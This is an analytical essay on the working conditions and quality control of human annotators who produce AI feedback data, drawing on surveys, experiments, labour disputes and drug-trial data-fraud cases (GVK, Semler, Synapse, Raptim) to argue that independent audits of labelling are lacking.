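A full record of a comparison may show that an annotator spent 40 seconds on two long answers, but not why. The annotator may have been lazy, or the vendor may have paid for only 40 seconds. If the vendor's timer caused the problem, dismissing the annotator won't help, because the next person will face the same timer. Sociologists who study data work have mostly looked for causes in how companies organise the job.

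### Studies of data work

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri made the subject widely known with their book *Ghost Work* (2019). They spent five years studying four online platforms, and interviewed and surveyed workers in India and the United States. The platforms hid these workers behind software, so buyers could treat them as part of it. Workers had to find tasks, work out instructions and spot dishonest buyers in unpaid time. Many helped each other by phone and in online forums. Tips about unclear instructions prevent mistakes, but Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators make mistakes independently, and those who discuss a task no longer do.

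Undervaluing data work can also cause failures that appear much later. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"*, Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners working on high-stakes uses of AI, such as health care, in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes trouble later. One reason was that AI careers reward building models, while the people who collect the data often do it on top of their normal jobs, with little extra pay or training. The practitioners were describing their own projects, so the 92% is not an independent count of failures.

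For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied who chooses the categories used to label data. They spent several weeks at two image annotation companies, in Buenos Aires and Sofia, and held 24 interviews with annotators, managers and computer vision practitioners. They concluded that clients' interests largely determine how annotators interpret the data, whereas many researchers had blamed biased labels on annotators' personal views. They also concluded that people in the companies come to see the clients' categories as natural. If a form offers only "helpful" and "unhelpful", for example, an annotator who finds a reply helpful but dangerous has nowhere to record the danger.

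Miceli and colleagues chose companies with clear hierarchies, partly because they expected labelling decisions to be easier to trace there. Clients may have less control over annotators elsewhere. But the forced choice in Anthropic's harmlessness data was a flaw of the same kind.

Clients also control the work through numbers. For *Making Data Work Count* (2023), Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues observed two annotation centres in smaller Indian cities and towns between June and August 2022. They found a belief in "total countability", the idea that managers can run everything in annotation, including speed, quality and workers, by counting. The counts strengthened clients' authority and left little room for annotators' discretion. If a manager counts only finished tasks and agreement with a reviewer, an annotator gains nothing by taking ten minutes to discover that both answers in a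 comparison rest on a false premise.

The study did not compare labels made under different counting systems, so it can't establish how much the counting reduces accuracy. A vendor can't stop counting, because gold questions and agreement scores depend on counting too, but it can give annotators a way to report what the counts leave out.

### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025), by AWU-CWA, a union for workers at Google's parent company Alphabet, and the advocacy group TechEquity, has the most detailed recent figures on working conditions in the United States. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year.

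The researchers recruited through social media and worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The percentages are therefore a better guide to these 160 people than to the whole industry. The researchers were also careless with some of their numbers, and at one point describe 31% as "nearly a quarter". They measured how many workers face each condition but did not examine any labels, so evidence that a condition makes labels worse has to come from other sources, and often there is none.

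| Condition | Survey figure | Possible effect on labels | Evidence for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time targets | 69% have them, and over half of these say they are often too short | Annotators judge by appearance | Workers' accounts, though one experiment found that time limits helped |
| Poor or unpaid training | 26% get no pay for training, and 46% get tasks they aren't trained for at least several times a week | Annotators guess at the rules | An experiment in which training helped |
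| Unclear scoring | 86% find the metrics somewhat or very unclear | Annotators copy the reviewer's taste | Workers' accounts |
| Sudden loss of work | Vendors have suspended 31%, most of them without pay | Annotators keep quiet about problems | Workers' accounts |
| Unknown client or purpose | No figure | Annotators take less care | An experiment with mixed results |
| No way to report a faulty guideline | No figure | Everyone repeats the same error | Workers' accounts |

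### Time targets

Paying only for a task's allotted time can reduce what careful workers earn per hour. A Telus worker told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about getting five minutes to check a YouTube video that could last three hours. If the check took ten minutes, Telus still paid for five. Other Telus workers reported a rate of $14 an hour. At that rate, a person who takes twice the allotted time earns $7 an hour.

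An annotator in a hurry can see which of two answers is longer and better formatted, but can't check the facts. Suppose annotators with enough time prefer a plain, accurate answer to a polished, wrong one 60% of the time. If time pressure makes them pick the polished answer automatically in 30% of comparisons, the accurate answer's share falls to 0.7 × 60% = 42%, and training pushes the model toward the wrong one. The rate at which two annotators agree would barely change, falling from 52% to 51%.

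Time targets also affect who judges the hard cases. More than 60% of respondents at least occasionally skip tasks or pass them on because the target is too short, and 33% do so frequently, every week. The longest comparisons may therefore go to the people most willing to rush.

Shorter deadlines don't always make labels worse. In 2016 Maddalena and colleagues asked workers on CrowdFlower, an online labour platform, to judge whether documents were relevant to a search. Workers given 25–30 seconds per document made the best judgements, better than workers with no limit. A limit may help people concentrate on tasks they can do at a glance, but it can't help with tasks that require looking things up, such as finding the right dose of a drug.

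Google's contractors have had to make that second kind of judgement. Alba (2023), in *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, reported deadlines as short as three minutes for checking the chatbot's answers on subjects including medication doses. Under the guidelines, raters did not need to "perform a rigorous fact check" when judging helpfulness. Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation instead of accuracy, and that the ratings don't directly affect its models' output. The first point is a reasonable defence for ratings of tone, but a rater can't sensibly judge how helpful an answer about blood pressure medicine is without knowing whether the dose is right.

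### Training and scoring

Workers have a reason to skip training when it is unpaid. Among the independent contractors in the survey, 56% received no pay for training. A WeLocalize rater said that employers "suggest" training instead of requiring it, to avoid paying for it. Although GlobalLogic expected 97% accuracy, one of its workers said that there was almost no training and that the guidelines didn't cover many of the AI responses raters saw each day.

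A 97% requirement may be reasonable for a task with clear answers. But annotators who match an answer key 80% of the time, as in the earlier examples, would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting at least 97 out of 100 right. To keep their jobs, they would have to learn what the reviewer likes or share answers, which would raise their scores without improving their judgement.

Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) tested ways of getting good labels from workers on Mechanical Turk and found that screening people for the right skills and training them worked better than common financial incentives. For the example order, a two-hour paid session for all 500 annotators would cost $50,000, or 6% of their pay. A vendor that leaves annotators to train in their own time saves this money but can't be sure anyone has read the guidelines.

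Scoring can be opaque even to specialists. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down a response. The worker said managers often avoided a proper appeal because of the labour involved, and advised people to raise their average by doing more tasks. If annotators follow this advice, the dispute stays unresolved and the next specialist may give the answer the reviewer expects. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

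### Payment that depends on the answer

Another Outlier worker described a project in which people had to make an AI model misbehave. They had two hours for each task and earned nothing if the model didn't fail in that time. A worker who is nearly out of time has a strong reason to call a borderline reply a failure. The laboratory would then overestimate the model's weaknesses and could train it to refuse harmless requests.

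The FDA treats this kind of payment as a warning sign in clinical trials. Under Part 54 of the US drug regulations, a company seeking approval for a drug must disclose any arrangement in which an investigator's pay could depend on the trial's outcome. The rule doesn't ban such payments, but the FDA can inspect that investigator's data or ask for a new analysis. Similarly, a laboratory that knew how the Outlier project paid its workers could recheck the failures they reported in the last few minutes.

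### Purpose and faulty guidelines

Google's raters told Alba that they didn't know where the chatbot answers came from or where their feedback went. An experiment by Chandler and Kapelner (2013) suggests that this may affect accuracy less than one would expect. They hired about 2,500 people on Mechanical Turk to mark cells in medical images. They told one group that it was helping researchers identify tumour cells, gave a second no explanation, and told a third that the researchers would throw its work away. People who knew the purpose were more likely to take the job and did more of it, but they were no more accurate than those given no explanation. Those told that their work would be thrown away were less accurate.

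Ordinary confidentiality may therefore do little harm to accuracy, provided annotators believe somebody uses their work. But the experiment didn't test a task where the right answer depends on its purpose. An annotator who doesn't know whether a chatbot is for doctors or schoolchildren can't tell whether a technical explanation is better than a simple one. A vendor can tell annotators who the chatbot is for without naming the client.

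Annotators also need a way to point out mistakes in the guidelines. One AI fact checker in Florida guessed that poor instructions cause 75% of poor or unusable work. A faulty instruction can do more damage than a careless annotator, because everyone who follows it makes the same mistake and their answers agree. Google's raters could contact Google only through a comment box on each task.

Workers who depend on the income may not report problems even when they have a way to do so. For a 2022 study, Miceli and Posada examined 210 sets of instructions and interviewed 55 workers, managers and buyers connected with platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina. They concluded that insecure work and economic dependence make people obey instructions instead of questioning them. European data workers face similar obstacles. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes 137 interviews by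 Claartje ter Hoeven's research team, which found that algorithms decide which tasks people get and that complaining is almost impossible.

### Who loses when work stops

Workers may also fear that they will lose their jobs if they complain. In May 2023 Ed Stackhouse, who rated Google's answers for a vendor called Appen, wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work could make Google's chatbot "faulty" and "dangerous". Appen dismissed him and five colleagues the next month, citing "business conditions". They filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles such disputes, alleging that Appen had fired them for organising. All six had their jobs back before the end of June. Google said the dispute was between Appen and its workers.

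A larger dispute followed at GlobalLogic in 2025. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google terminates 200 AI contractors*, which summarises Wired's reporting, more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs. Most of them worked through GlobalLogic, where the "super raters" needed a master's degree or a doctorate. Some heard that the project was ramping down. Others believed they lost their jobs because they had complained about pay and conditions, and two filed complaints with the labour board. Google again said that working conditions were up to the vendor.

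The ramp-down explanation is plausible, since Google was reportedly developing an AI model to rate answers. Whatever the true reason, the remaining raters have good cause to keep quiet about a bad guideline if they believe their colleagues lost their jobs for complaining.

#### The end of Sama

Sama's workers in Kenya faced similar uncertainty in February 2026, when Swedish newspapers reported that workers there were labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. For *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman she calls Grace, who had worked for Sama for over a decade and earned about $230 a month before tax. Grace said that Meta emptied the work queues the night the story came out, and that people then began looking for the source of the leak. She recalled being warned, "if we find you, we are going to deal with you." Neither company replied to Arends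 before she published.

AP's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026) reports that Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs in April after Meta ended its contract. Meta told reporters that Sama did not meet its standards. In a statement quoted by NDTV, Sama replied that it had "consistently met" the operational, security and quality standards its clients required. Grace and several colleagues understood that the newspaper story was the reason. Neither company has published evidence about the labels, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were bad.

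*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that Sama was closing and selling its assets. The lawsuits include one in which about 200 former content moderators seek $1.6 billion over low pay, long hours and poor mental health support. Sama had earlier said that it paid four times the local minimum wage and offered unlimited mental health support. Meta says it requires its contractors to pay above the industry standard and provide trained support on site.

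If the moderators win, a company in liquidation may have little left to pay them. They are also suing Meta, and Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in 2024 that those claims could go ahead. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, a human rights group, wants compensation for the workers and stricter regulation of outsourcing. The group argues that the present system leaves workers pursuing a contractor instead of the company that benefits from their work.

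A vendor's collapse hurts its buyers too. A laboratory that later discovers bad labels may be unable to get a refund or, if the vendor held the only list matching workers' names to their codes, to trace who made them. But the laboratory can hire another vendor the same week, while workers such as Grace have to start again.

### Experiments on pay and quality

Several experiments have tested whether better pay improves the work, and the results are less encouraging than many critics of the industry might hope. Mason and Watts (2009) varied what they paid people on Mechanical Turk for putting images in order and solving word puzzles. Higher pay made people do more work, but not better work. Those who earned more also thought they deserved more, so they felt no better paid than the others.

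Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) found that very low pay went with worse data among survey-takers in India on Mechanical Turk, but not among Americans. Pay that seems trivial to an American researcher may be someone else's main income, which could explain the difference.

An unexpected raise can increase output more than a higher starting wage. Gilchrist, Luca and Malhotra (2016) hired 266 people for a data entry job. Some were hired at $3 an hour, some at $4, and some accepted $3 and then received an unexpected raise to $4. The group with the unexpected raise got the most done, while those hired at $4 did no better than those who stayed on $3. Vendors can hardly surprise the same people every month, so the finding has limited practical use. But it suggests that cutting pay halfway through a project, as some vendors do, could cost more than it saves.

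Bonuses for accuracy work on some tasks. Ho and colleagues (2015) found that they improved proofreading, where people who look harder find more errors, but not reading handwriting, where extra effort helps less. Checking the facts in an answer resembles proofreading, but judging whether a reply is warm enough probably doesn't, so a bonus may not improve those judgments.

Bonuses can also reward the wrong thing. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested 14 incentive schemes on about 2,000 workers who answered questions about a website. Most made no clear difference. The most successful combined money with a prompt to think about how other people would respond. Paying annotators to predict other people's answers is sensible when a question has a right answer, but when they are asked for their own preference, it gives them a reason to report what they think others would choose.

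These experiments mostly varied pay among people who were already on a platform and doing short jobs, so they can't show whether a vendor that pays $100 an hour attracts better oncologists than one that pays $50, or keeps them long enough to learn the guidelines. Most of the experiments also used Mechanical Turk, which Amazon was shutting down in September 2026 (Schlosser, 2026, *'Losing a piece of my life'*). None tested specialists comparing chatbot answers.

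A vendor could answer part of this question with an experiment. In the example order, it could randomly choose 250 annotators to work without a timer and be paid for all their reading time, and leave the other 250 on the usual terms. If each annotator answered ten gold questions, a difference in accuracy of about three percentage points would probably not be due to chance. No vendor has published such a test. The effect of better pay on the accuracy of preference data is unknown, so for now the case for better pay has to rest mainly on fairness to workers.

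### Surveillance and trust

Vendors that doubt their annotators' honesty usually respond by watching them more closely. Ravid and colleagues (2023) combined results from 94 samples, with more than 23,000 workers, and found that electronic monitoring slightly increased stress, with no sign that it improved performance. These studies mostly concern ordinary performance, so monitoring might still catch fraud, such as an annotator lending out an account.

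Control can even make people less cooperative. In a laboratory game by Falk and Kosfeld (2006), one player decided how many of 120 points to give up for another player's benefit. The second player could trust the first or force a minimum contribution. When the second player could require at least 10 points, the first gave an average of 23 if trusted and 17.5 if the minimum was imposed. Other researchers later repeated the game and also found this reaction, but it was usually too weak to make control a bad choice overall.

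A field experiment by Nagin and colleagues (2002) comes closer to the problem of invented labels. Callers at a fundraising company earned more when they reported more pledges, so some reported pledges that nobody had made. The company called donors back to check, and varied how many false pledges it appeared to catch. Some callers cheated more when the checks seemed weaker, but many did not. Callers who thought their employer was unfair and uncaring increased their cheating the most.

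Vendors therefore need some checks that annotators believe will work, but they may need fewer if they treat people well. How vendors use the results also matters. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings*, a study of AI in the workplace that included data annotators in sub-Saharan Africa, found that monitoring was more useful for coaching than for evaluating performance. In coaching, workers could put the feedback in context and adopt what made sense, whereas evaluations often lacked that context and seemed arbitrary. If an annotator's agreement score drops, talking to them is an easy way to find out whether carelessness or harder questions caused it.

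Clinical trials rely on this kind of openness as well as on inspections. ICH E8(R1), a guideline on study design that accompanies the GCP standard, recommends a culture of open dialogue about what matters most to a trial's quality. A nurse who finds an instruction impossible to follow can tell the investigator, who can ask the sponsor to amend the protocol. Annotators who fear suspension and don't know who the client is have no similar way to get an instruction changed.

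### Voluntary standards

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit founded by companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, has also published sourcing guidelines for companies that buy data work. They ask buyers to do five things:

1. Choose a suitable way of paying, and pay at least a local living wage.
2. Run a pilot before the main project.
3. Select workers who suit the task.
4. Give them tested instructions or training materials.
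5. Set up clear and regular communication with them.

A pilot would show how long a comparison takes, so the buyer can set a fair time target. Regular communication would give annotators a way to report a faulty instruction. Google DeepMind worked with Partnership on AI to put the guidelines into practice, and they published a case study in 2022. It describes changes in how DeepMind planned and reviewed its projects, but doesn't compare label quality before and after. The guidelines are voluntary, and no outside body checks whether buyers follow them.

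Fairwork, a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates the companies that supply the work. It gives each platform up to ten points, two for each of five principles: fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform gets a point only if Fairwork finds enough evidence that it meets the standard. For fair management, the evidence includes a proper way for workers to appeal decisions such as suspensions.

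Fairwork publishes lists of changes that platforms have made after talking to its researchers, such as clearer contracts and better appeal procedures. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, and Fairwork doesn't measure whether they improve the data. Its ratings don't bind a platform's clients. Its 2023 assessment of Sama didn't protect Sama's workers when Meta ended the contract.

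## Audits, inspections and penalties

Fairwork can publish a low score for a vendor, but it can't demand the vendor's records or stop a laboratory from using the vendor's data. Drug regulators can inspect a contract research organisation (CRO) and refuse its data. Since 2014 they have rejected studies from several CROs, in each case after the data had passed other checks.

### Four checks on a trial

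The CRO first checks its own work. For example, a laboratory that measures drug levels in blood includes samples of known concentration and repeats the run if their results are wrong. These samples work much like gold questions.

The sponsor's monitors follow the trial while it runs. Under section 3.11.4 of ICH E6(R3) (European Medicines Agency edition), people may not monitor a site where they help conduct the trial. Monitors should compare data with source records and look for missing values, outliers and an "unexpected lack of variability", which can mean that someone has copied or invented results.

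An audit examines whether these arrangements are adequate. If a monitor finds a wrong dose in a patient's record, the hospital corrects it, but an auditor who finds 20 wrong doses that the monitor missed has to work out whether the monitoring plan, the monitor's training or the time allowed for visits was at fault. The sponsor appoints the auditors, who should be independent of whatever they examine. E6(R3) doesn't require an audit of every trial.

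Public inspectors can examine the sponsor as well as the CRO and the hospitals, and the sponsor can't choose who inspects it.

### An audit from start to finish

Most known CRO scandals involve bioequivalence studies, which test whether a generic medicine delivers the same amount of drug as the original. In a typical study, perhaps 24 volunteers take both products on separate occasions, and the CRO measures the drug in their blood over the following hours. Regulators usually accept the generic if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two products' drug levels lies between 80% and 125%.

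Suppose a drug company wants to audit such a study before applying to sell its generic. It first sets the scope. E6(R3) suggests considering the trial's importance to the application, its size and complexity, the risk to participants and any known problems. The company might ask the auditor to concentrate on how the CRO handled blood samples, because swapping a few could make a failed study look successful.

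The auditor then has to select the records, since a dishonest CRO would offer only clean files. If staff swapped samples from four of the 24 volunteers, checking six at random gives a 71% chance of including at least one of the four.

For each selected volunteer, the auditor traces the result in the final table back to the instrument's original file, the freezer log and the nurse's note of when she took the blood. The auditor also has to check the results the CRO threw out. Laboratories can have good reasons to repeat a measurement, but a laboratory that repeats only unfavorable measurements can keep doing so until the drug passes.

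Auditors usually grade their findings as minor, major or critical. A missing signature might be minor, while swapped blood samples are critical. The CRO then responds with proposed corrective action, which should address the cause as well as the error. For example, if a manager told a technician to swap the samples, retraining the technician won't prevent another swap.

In a letter to Raptim Research, a contract research organization near Mumbai, the FDA (2025) said a thorough response required the company to find the root cause, establish how far the problem extended and report whether the people responsible could still influence study data. The agency also said it would confirm the corrections at a future inspection.

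### Why regulators leave audit reports alone

Under section 3.11.2.2 of E6(R3), regulators should not routinely ask for a sponsor's audit reports, to protect the "independence and value of the audit function". A sponsor that expected the FDA to read every finding might commission fewer audits, or prefer auditors who wrote vaguely. Regulators can still ask for a report if they suspect or have evidence of serious violations, or during legal proceedings. Where the law requires it, the sponsor provides an audit certificate, which confirms that an audit took place without revealing its findings.

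Because these audits are confidential, if one sponsor discovers that a contract research organization (CRO) is swapping samples and quietly takes its business elsewhere, the CRO's other clients may never hear about it. Confidentiality is still reasonable for clinical trials, because inspectors can examine the original records themselves. A data vendor couldn't use that argument to keep its audits private, since no inspector checks its labels.

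### Four CROs with unreliable data

#### GVK Biosciences

French inspectors visited GVK's site in Hyderabad, India, in May 2014 and found manipulated electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity), according to Mezher (2015), in *EMA Recommends Suspending Drugs over GVK Data Integrity Issues*. *European Medicines Agency recommends suspension of 79 UK drugs trialled at GVK*, a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, dates the tracings from July 2008 to 2013. According to the summary, the inspectors found apparent falsification in all nine trials they examined, involving at least ten people. If those dates are right, the practice went undetected for almost six years.

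A heart tracing doesn't measure how much drug is in the blood, so the bioequivalence results could have been right. But the European Medicines Agency's *GVK Biosciences* explains that the agency doubted the site's trials in general, because the manipulation was systematic, lasted for years and involved many staff. The agency recommended suspending about 700 forms and strengths of medicines. About 300 others stayed on sale because their makers had enough evidence from elsewhere. These figures count each tablet strength separately, so the number of distinct drugs is smaller.

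#### Semler Research

The FDA inspected Semler, a contract research organization in Bangalore, in autumn 2015. According to an FDA letter, Semler later acknowledged that its server held a spreadsheet documenting the substitution and manipulation of volunteers' samples. Semler said it couldn't determine who had created the file.

The World Health Organization also inspected Semler in 2015. Outsourcing-Pharma's *WHO says Semler Research manipulated data and warns repeat studies may needed* (2016) reports the WHO's view that several people at different levels must have cooperated in the manipulation. A check that relies on one employee to catch another is weak against such collusion.

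Semler hired outside consultants to audit the affected studies, but in April 2016 FDA told drug companies to repeat Semler's work, in its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*. Europe suspended affected products in July. FDAnews' *EMA suspends 136 drugs over flawed bioequivalence studies* counts 136 products and Citeline's *Semler Dirty Data* counts nearly 300, perhaps because they count strengths and national licences differently. Neither regulator has published the date the manipulation began. EMA's *Semler* explains that some generic HIV medicines stayed on the European market because other studies supported them.

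#### Synapse Labs

At Synapse, a contract research organization in Pune, different volunteers' results looked too similar. People absorb and clear drugs at different rates, so a graph of one volunteer's drug level over time should not closely match another's. In its June 2024 letter to the company, the FDA described one pair of graphs in which the levels differed by less than 20% at 13 of the 15 points with reliable measurements. Synapse replied that they differed by 183% at the last point. The FDA called this misleading because both readings at that point were too low for the test to measure reliably. In the same study, Synapse had also replaced valid measurements with repeat ones, and the study passed only because of the replacements.

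In another study, four groups of volunteers received iron products a few days apart. The ratio of the generic to the original was 1.18, 1.36 and 1.22 in the first three groups, and their combined result was too high to pass. The fourth group's ratio was 0.83, which brought the overall result within the limits. A swing like that could occur by chance, but the FDA found the difference between groups statistically significant and thought Synapse should have investigated it.

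Spanish inspectors visited Synapse in November 2020 and November 2022, and their critical findings led to a European review in July 2023, according to EMA's *CHMP List of questions* (2023). EMA's *Synapse Labs Pvt. Ltd* reports that the review covered more than 400 medicines, of which about 35 had enough other evidence to keep or obtain a licence. A re-examination added one more, according to EMA's *Synapse*, before the European Commission issued its binding decision in May 2024, three and a half years after the first Spanish inspection. The FDA rejected all of Synapse's studies a month later. It isn't publicly known when the problems started.

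#### Raptim Research

Raptim's case, the most recent on the FDA's list, involved tests of how a drug passes through donated human skin. Raptim divided each donor's skin into 20 pieces and measured the drug passing through each. The FDA compared two studies that Raptim had run about a month apart for different sponsors. Eight supposedly different donors had nearly identical results across the two studies. A second pair of studies contained more matches.

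Raptim argued that well-controlled tests can give very similar results. The FDA replied that the research Raptim cited compared averages, which vary less than results from individual pieces of skin. In Raptim's own data, pieces from a single donor differed widely, so close matches between pieces from different people were implausible. The FDA concluded that Raptim had falsified data, apparently by reusing skin samples whose results it already knew.

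FDA inspectors raised concerns about Raptim's repeated measurements in March 2019 and returned in April 2023. In March 2025, the agency rejected all of Raptim's skin and other laboratory studies. It is judging Raptim's studies in people case by case (FDA, 2025). The agency has not said how many medicines relied on Raptim, because the law treats a drug company's choice of contract research organization as confidential.

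FDA's *Notifications on Data Integrity* also lists Panexcell and Synchron, two more Indian companies, in 2021, and FDA slides add Cetero Research, a Houston company, in 2011. CPHI Online's *Europe's CHMP recommends suspension of medicines tested by Panexcell over flawed studies* reports that none of the medicines Panexcell tested for EU companies had adequate data from another source.

### Who paid

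The drug companies that bought the studies had to replace them. In the Synapse case, FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* (2024) gave makers of approved generics 30 days to choose whether to repeat the study elsewhere, usually within a year, or withdraw the product. Until the FDA accepts a new study, the generic has a "BX" rating. Doctors can still prescribe it, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists automatically substitute it for the brand-name drug. Generics get much of their US business through this substitution.

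Regulators acted without showing that the medicines had hurt anyone. The EMA found no evidence of harm or lack of effect from the medicines GVK, Semler and Synapse had tested, and the FDA has reported no safety signal from those that Synapse or Raptim tested. Many of the generics were probably fine, but the studies were the evidence that they were equivalent to the originals, and the sponsor remains responsible for its CRO's data. To avoid shortages, European countries could keep critically important medicines on sale while companies gathered new data.

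For the CROs, the main penalty was the rejection of their data, including data from studies in which nobody had proved fraud. A narrower penalty would deter very little. The vendor in the earlier example, whose subcontractor used a script, could hide the problem and keep $83,000. If the laboratory has a 5% chance of discovering this and can claim only a refund, the vendor loses about $4,000 on average by hiding it. To make concealment unprofitable, the penalty would have to exceed $1.66 million, twice the annotators' pay for the whole order.

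India, where most of these CROs are based, has also increased the penalty for submitting false data. IANS's *Centre introduces stricter penalties for fake data in drug applications* (2026) reports that the country's licensing authorities can now debar applicants who support their applications with fabricated data. A drug company that chooses a CRO carelessly could therefore be debarred as well as lose the study.

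### What the checks caught and missed

Public inspectors or a regulator's data analysts found the problems at all four CROs. The sponsors' own checks did worse in these cases. Synapse told the FDA that sponsors and independent monitors had audited its quality system and reported nothing critical.

One reason is that each sponsor sees only its own studies. In Raptim's case, the matching results were in studies for different sponsors, so neither could have found the match by auditing its own data. The FDA could, because both sponsors had sent it their results. Raptim could have found the match too, and the FDA criticised its quality system for missing it.

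The published cases are the ones that sponsors missed, so they don't show that sponsors' audits are useless. When an audit uncovers fraud before a company applies for approval, the company can drop the CRO and run the study again, and the public may never find out.

Inspectors also missed problems. GVK's manipulation lasted at least five years, and Synapse pointed out that several regulators, including the FDA, had inspected it without detecting problems in the data they later rejected. An inspector has a few days to read a small share of the records, which a forger can make consistent with each other.

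Comparing results across people and studies worked much better at Synapse and Raptim. The FDA wrote to Raptim that it would not expect a company's records to document how it falsified data. Semler's spreadsheet was a lucky exception. A data vendor's records could look just as tidy, so an auditor also has to test whether the choices look like they were made by separate people.

### Which checks exist for feedback data

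| Check | In a drug trial | For human feedback data |
|---|---|---|
| The seller checks its own work | The CRO's quality control | Reviewers and gold questions |
| The buyer checks the seller | The sponsor's monitors | Tests of each batch, and sometimes repeat judgements |
| Independent auditors check the process | Audits for the sponsor | Security and management audits, with no published audit of the judgements |
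| A public authority checks everyone | Inspections | No authority with the job of checking labels |

Vendors' internal review catches a good deal of bad work, as the dismissals on OpenAI's projects suggest. But the vendor pays the reviewers and wants to deliver the batch on time. Former contractors on Scale AI's Bulba Experts programme said supervisors couldn't keep up with spam. An outside auditor could have found how much of the spam reached Google.

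AI laboratories' tests on each batch of data are narrower than a clinical trial sponsor's monitoring, because a monitor can trace a result back to the patient's chart. Some laboratories may also inspect their vendors' records, but few details of their checks are public.

Like Raptim's sponsors, a laboratory can't see what its vendor delivers to other customers. A vendor can't easily sell one comparison twice, because each laboratory supplies answers from its own models, but it could sell the same expert-written answer or rubric to two laboratories as original work. Confidentiality agreements would stop the laboratories from comparing what they bought, and no regulator receives both files. There is no public evidence that a vendor has done this, but it is hard to see how anyone outside the vendor would discover it.

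The European Commission's AI Office and national data protection authorities can regulate parts of the trade in human feedback data, but none of them is responsible for checking whether, for example, the person who judged a set of chemistry answers was really a chemist.

#### What certificates cover

Vendors often show clients a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm examines the vendor's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year.

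In a SOC 2 report, processing integrity concerns whether a system processes data completely, accurately and with authorisation. It does not measure label quality, so software that accurately records 2,000 random clicks can meet the standard. The report is still useful to a laboratory that worries about leaks, and the controls on who can alter records also matter for label quality.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification requires policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. The standard lists possible controls on suppliers and on the quality and origin of data, though an organisation can leave one out if it justifies doing so. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. This means that an outside body found a working management system at Anthropic, but that body did not have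 to interview annotators or judge their comparisons again.

The ISO/IEC 5259 series is more relevant because it covers data quality for analytics and machine learning. Part 2 describes ways to measure data quality, Part 3 sets requirements for managing it, and Part 4 describes a process for achieving it, including how to organise labelling. Part 5 covers governance, or how an organisation's leaders direct and oversee this work. A laboratory could write Parts 3 and 4 into a contract, and an auditor could check whether the vendor follows them.

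However, the series leaves the organisation to choose measures and targets that suit its purpose. A vendor might aim for complete records with no duplicates, and the example order would meet that target despite the ten people who chose at random. The laboratory would also have to specify gold questions, shared items or another test of the judgements themselves.

### What laboratories publish

A buyer that publishes its methods gives outsiders some chance to find mistakes. Meta's 2023 Llama 2 paper disclosed that the company had collected more than 1.4 million preference comparisons and described the tests annotators had to pass. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper reported how often annotators agreed with each other.

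Newer system cards, the documents that laboratories publish with their models, contain less information on this subject. OpenAI's GPT-5 card from 2025 lists information from "human trainers and researchers" as one source of training data, but doesn't state how many people there were or how often they agreed. Anthropic's Claude 4 card from the same year explains that workers choose between answers and test the models' safety, and repeats the company's commitment to fair pay and safe conditions. It doesn't name the vendors or give an error rate.

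Laboratories have some good reasons to disclose little. The guidelines can reveal how a laboratory wants a future model to behave, and a list of vendors would help thieves find targets. But an agreement rate or the share of judgements a vendor removed would reveal very little sensitive information.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford University, scores AI companies on how much they disclose. In the first edition, in 2023, ten companies earned an average of 17% of the available points for data labour, which included wages, instructions and the use of outside firms. The December 2025 edition covered 13 companies and asked about newly created human data, the instructions for making it and labour practices. Total scores averaged 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, and ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. The average fell partly because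 the questions were harder and new companies were added.

A high score on the index means that a company disclosed a lot, not that its data is good. A company could earn a point for publishing its annotators' instructions even if the instructions were poor. The index also depends on what companies choose to reveal, and its researchers can't visit a vendor to check.

### Customers leaving Scale AI

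Without inspectors, the heaviest penalty most vendors face is losing a customer. Scale AI lost several after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025 for $14.3 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. The known reasons for these departures are mixed, so they don't clearly show that the market punishes bad data.

Google planned to leave Scale soon after Scale's deal with Meta was announced, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters. The deal had raised fears that Meta would learn about its rivals' work through Scale, which would be a sensible reason to leave even if every label were perfect. By then, more than a year had passed since the period covered by the internal documents on spam at Bulba Experts. If spam reached Google in that period, it didn't make Google leave immediately. Scale's filters may instead have worked, as the company says.

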